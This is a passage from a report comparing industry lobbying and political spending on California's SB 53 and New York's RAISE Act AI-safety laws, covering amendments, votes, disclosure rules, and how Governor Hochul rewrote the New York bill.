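Removing the audits was probably the biggest loss for the bill's supporters. The audit requirement had been in the bill for about seven weeks and wouldn't have taken effect until 2030. Without it, the state depends heavily on developers' own reports and on employees who are willing to speak up. The new maximum fine is also small for the companies involved. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2 percent of that for a violation.

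The committee doesn't identify which opponent asked for which change. At least one change seems to have done little for the trade groups that wrote the joint letter, since they objected to any revenue threshold. The groups thanked Wiener for the amendments but still wanted 60 days to fix violations before being penalized, a more flexible deadline for reporting incidents, and enforcement limited to serious failures.

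The Legislature passed the bill without meeting those demands. *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) shows that the committee approved it 12–1, and the full Assembly passed it 45–7 the next day, according to the final Senate floor analysis. The final Senate vote, on 13 September, was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), whereas the Senate had voted unanimously for the smaller bill in May.

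The Senate's list of positions, which staff checked on 9 September, differs slightly from the Assembly's. It leaves out Anthropic and the Chamber of Progress, and lists CalChamber, TechNet and the CCIA simply as opposed. OpenAI, Meta and Google aren't on the Senate's list either.

### The sponsors' spending

CalMatters and Lima-Strong don't give spending figures for Encode, the Secure AI Project or Economic Security California Action. Encode's July press release names people who spoke for the sponsors, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, but doesn't mention a lobbying firm.

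Among the bill's other supporters, TechEquity, whose advocacy arm backed SB 53, spent nearly $200,000 in 2025. Common Sense Media reported more than $94,000 for the first half of the year, and Tech Oversight California reported $1,500. All three had other priorities, and Common Sense was one of the main groups campaigning for AB 1064. These sums are far smaller than Meta's or Google's, but TechEquity's is larger than OpenAI's.

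### Political committees and donations

Meta transferred $20 million to its new political committee in July 2025, while the Assembly was considering SB 53. In August, the company gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties.

Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to another committee, California Leads, which still had more than $9.5 million at the end of the year. A legislator voting on an AI bill would have had good reason to notice this money.

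Google made a $10,000 behested payment at Wiener's request in June, after the Senate had passed the smaller version of SB 53 and before Wiener expanded it. The payment was legal, and Wiener then made the bill tougher on Google, so it's poor evidence that the company bought favours.

### State lobbying since SB 53

OpenAI stayed active in California after Newsom signed SB 53. In December 2025, its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged legislators not to require AI developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in a model's training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

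OpenAI was also pursuing a ballot initiative, which would let it bypass the Legislature and take a proposal directly to voters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed the initiative alongside SB 1047 and SB 53. In January 2026 Ann O'Leary signed OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state campaign filing that lists the company as a sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition committee. The filing doesn't show that O'Leary was a registered lobbyist. Contributions to the committee belong in campaign reports, not lobbying reports, so OpenAI's lobbying total for 2026 could look modest even if the company spends heavily on California politics.

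Overall lobbying doesn't seem to have surged in 2026. Subtracting Capitol Weekly's total for 2025 from its total for the first 18 months of the session leaves about $178 million in payments to lobbying firms from January to June 2026, close to the half-year average for 2025. The figure covers clients of every kind, so AI companies' spending could still have risen sharply.

In an opinion column, *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged*, Smith (2026) called the technology industry a clear loser in the June primary after it had put tens of millions of dollars into committees and campaigns.

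The dispute over AB 1018 was still going on in August 2026. Amendments had narrowed the bill substantially, but the Orange County Business Council remained opposed because it would still create new state rules and liabilities for businesses using automated decision systems (OCBC 2026).

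## How did lobbying on New York's RAISE Act compare?

Opponents of New York's RAISE Act failed to stop it in the legislature in June 2025, then spent six months pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. Hochul signed the bill in December, after its sponsors agreed to replace most of it with text from SB 53. The best-documented spender was the American Innovators Network, the startup coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. It signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising.

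### The bill and the governor's power to change it

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. As passed, it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have required them to publish safety policies, report safety incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

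The RAISE Act's ban on releasing unsafe models made it closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Its threshold was also broader than SB 53's in that it ignored revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup that probably trains large models but has little to sell.

A New York governor can put off acting on a bill until the end of the year. Once it reaches her desk, she has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on "chapter amendments" with its sponsors, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Under these, she signs the bill and the legislature passes the agreed changes the following year. Newsom could only sign or veto SB 1047, but Hochul could negotiate changes to the RAISE Act, so lobbyists who had lost the vote in June could still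 push for substantial changes.

### What New York makes lobbyists disclose

New York lobbyists must register if they expect more than $5,000 a year in lobbying pay and expenses. Each registration covers two years and includes the money and activity the lobbyist expects, according to the State of New York's *Lobbyist Statement of Registration*. Lobbyists file a separate registration for each client and attach any written contract, according to the text of the law in Justia's *Statement of Registration* (2022).

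Clients file their own reports by 15 July and 15 January. The law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Semi-annual reports* (2022), requires them to list each lobbyist's pay, the bills lobbied on, and the people lobbied. The state's Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government has put filings from 2019 onwards online for public download, according to Reinvent Albany's *Ethics Commission Publishes Trove of NYS Lobbying Filings*.

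| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists or their firms report | Every two months | Every quarter |
| Clients report | Twice a year | Every quarter |
| Bill numbers | Required | Usual, but filers can give a brief description |
| Who was lobbied | Person, organisation or legislative body | Agencies, but not individual legislators or staff |
| Contracts | Attached to the public registration | Reports give the firm's name and the amount paid |
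| Spending on each bill | Not required | Not required |
| A client's funders | Some contributions over $2,500 | Not in lobbying reports |

New York's rules require more disclosure overall, but they have gaps. They seem to let a client report lobbying the Senate without naming a particular senator. Clients must disclose their funders only if they spend more than $15,000 on lobbying and devote at least 3 percent of their total spending to lobbying in New York. The funder rule also exempts charities and doesn't cover membership dues, so a coalition funded by dues could keep its members' payments private.

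New York's lobbyists report sooner than California's. They have 15 days after each two-month period to file, according to Justia's *2017 New York Laws* (2017), so their reports for September and October 2025 would have been due about a month before Hochul decided on the bill. The clients' reports for the second half of the year came after her decision.

### The American Innovators Network

The network began its campaign while the bill was still before the legislature. It sent lawmakers a memo opposing the RAISE Act and two other AI bills, and planned to spend at least six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*.

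Transformer found the contracts worth more than $250,000 in state disclosure records. In one, the lobbying firm J Strategies promised "hyperlocal activation services". It would recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and mobilise the public through social media, online petitions and community outreach. Much of this is closer to public campaigning than to meeting legislators, and a reader would learn very little about it from a payment total alone.

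The advertising figures come from the platforms' records. The network spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act. Those ads appeared more than 6 million times, starting in late June. The network spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook ads between the start of June and early August, and some of these ads gave viewers a form letter to send to Hochul. It also advertised on X, which doesn't publish what advertisers spend.

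The contracts and ads add up to more than $350,000, but Transformer gives a total of "at least $300,000", perhaps because the contracts paid for some of the ads. Both figures include spending on more than the RAISE Act, since the contracts covered lobbying across the state and some of the ads attacked other bills.

The network reported $40,000 of lobbying in California for the first half of 2025. It seems to have put considerably more into New York, though the contracts there cover a longer period and show promised payments instead of actual ones. New York lobbyists earned a record $384.8 million in 2025, according to Mann (2026), in *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year*, and the network's contracts come to only a small part of that, less than a tenth of 1 percent.

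### AI companies and the bill's supporters

Big technology companies increased their New York lobbying on AI after 2023. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). That was a month after the legislature passed the bill, so Anthropic's registered lobbying can't have affected the vote.

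Anyone who wants these companies' totals or the names of their lobbying firms would have to look in the commission's database. The same is true of OpenAI and of Encode, which sponsored both California bills. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes OpenAI's lobbying in New York but doesn't give how much OpenAI spent on it.

Supporters were at least as visible as opponents in the legislature. Of 79 letters that legislators received about the bill, 73 supported it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for technology regulation, helped organise a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents. The number of letters is a poor guide to what either side spent, though, because letters cost little to send.

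### The arguments over the bill and the money

The American Innovators Network argued that the three AI bills would discourage startups, restrict open-source development and give the biggest companies more power. The Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the RAISE Act had no clear policy rationale. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, the group also said the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. That seems greatly exaggerated, since very few startups spend $100 million on training.

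The objection about open-source models is stronger. The AI Alliance, an association whose members include companies and universities, said the bill would make developers liable for uses they couldn't control and effectively stop them from releasing open frontier models in New York. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back or monitor its use, so a ban on releasing risky models would affect that developer more than one that keeps its model on its own servers.

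Anthropic also had doubts. Co-founder Jack Clark said some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill was a real risk to smaller companies.

Bores said he had given the top AI companies an early draft about a year before the fight over Hochul's signature, and a second draft before he introduced the bill. Some sent detailed comments. He complained that California venture capital groups hadn't proposed any serious edits and then tried to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". He said this had "drowned out" the debate. Gounardes said he hadn't seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his children's online safety bill two years earlier.

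After Hochul signed the bill, its authors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that opponents had "spent millions". The published amounts are much smaller. Besides the network's $300,000 or so, The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the AI Alliance spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on ads. Alphabet's and Meta's lobbying could make the total much larger, so the bill's authors may be right, but they didn't show how they reached their figure.

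The bill passed the legislature with support from both parties, so it's also hard to argue that money drowned out the debate there. That complaint better fits the six months after the bill passed.

### How Hochul rewrote it

In early December Hochul sent the bill's sponsors a draft that replaced the entire bill with SB 53's text, almost word for word. Legislative leaders wouldn't accept a straight copy, and for several days a veto looked likely, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). The two sides reached a deal by 19 December, when Hochul signed.

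| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | $100 million in training costs | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Unsafe models | Ban on release | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, repeat violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

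The bill's sponsors also won a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and a requirement for developers to describe their safety measures "in detail". Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

The 72-hour deadline may be a smaller win than it looks. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the agreed version also narrowed what counts as an incident, mostly to events that have already caused harm. The original bill would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) straight away, but the new wording requires this only if the theft leads to death or injury. Gounardes's office confirmed that the original wording was meant to close that loophole.

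Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A second version, proposed by November 2026, would require independent audits and could limit the computing resources AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

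### Who asked for the changes

AI companies and startups had urged New York to move closer to SB 53, according to Axios. Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC, argued publicly that matching California would create a national standard. But Hochul seems to have gone further than Tech:NYC wanted. The group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, according to unnamed sources in Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act…*

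OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Politico that he and the company's other lobbyists had particular success in shaping both states' laws through their governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode agrees that OpenAI weakened the RAISE Act, largely by pressing Hochul to follow California. Lehane had a reason to take credit, and Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed over his work on SB 53, had a reason to blame the company. Still, agreement between two opponents is some evidence of OpenAI's influence. Gounardes put more emphasis on venture capitalists, and confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

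The evidence about who influenced the fines points only to Governor Hochul. She reportedly wanted a flat $1 million maximum, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. SB 53 had the same maximum, so the figure could have been copied along with other text from that bill without anyone in New York asking for it. The higher maximum for repeat violations looks like a concession to the legislature. Lobbying reports can't show who sought changes to the fines, because a lobbyist who lists the RAISE Act and the governor's office doesn't have to say what the client wanted changed.

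Both sides also helped Hochul raise campaign money. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000, about as much as the American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts were worth. Samuels and technology investor Ron Conway helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco. Hochul's spokesperson said donations did not affect the governor's decisions.

### Election spending against Bores

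The largest sums were spent on Bores's race for Congress and count as election spending, not lobbying. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running ads against Bores in the week Hochul sent out the rewrite. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big spent $118,350 in one week that month. Spending against Bores had reached $1.1 million by February 2026, when a committee backed by Anthropic spent $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Leading the Future eventually spent about $8 million, according to CNBC, roughly 30 times the value of the American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts.

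The first ads ran months before the primary, and Lapowsky suggests that the committee may also have wanted to influence Hochul. An anonymous source who had read the governor's draft said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That is a guess, and most of the $8 million came after Hochul had signed the bill. Josh Vlasto, one of the committee's leaders, later told CNBC that it supported the RAISE Act.
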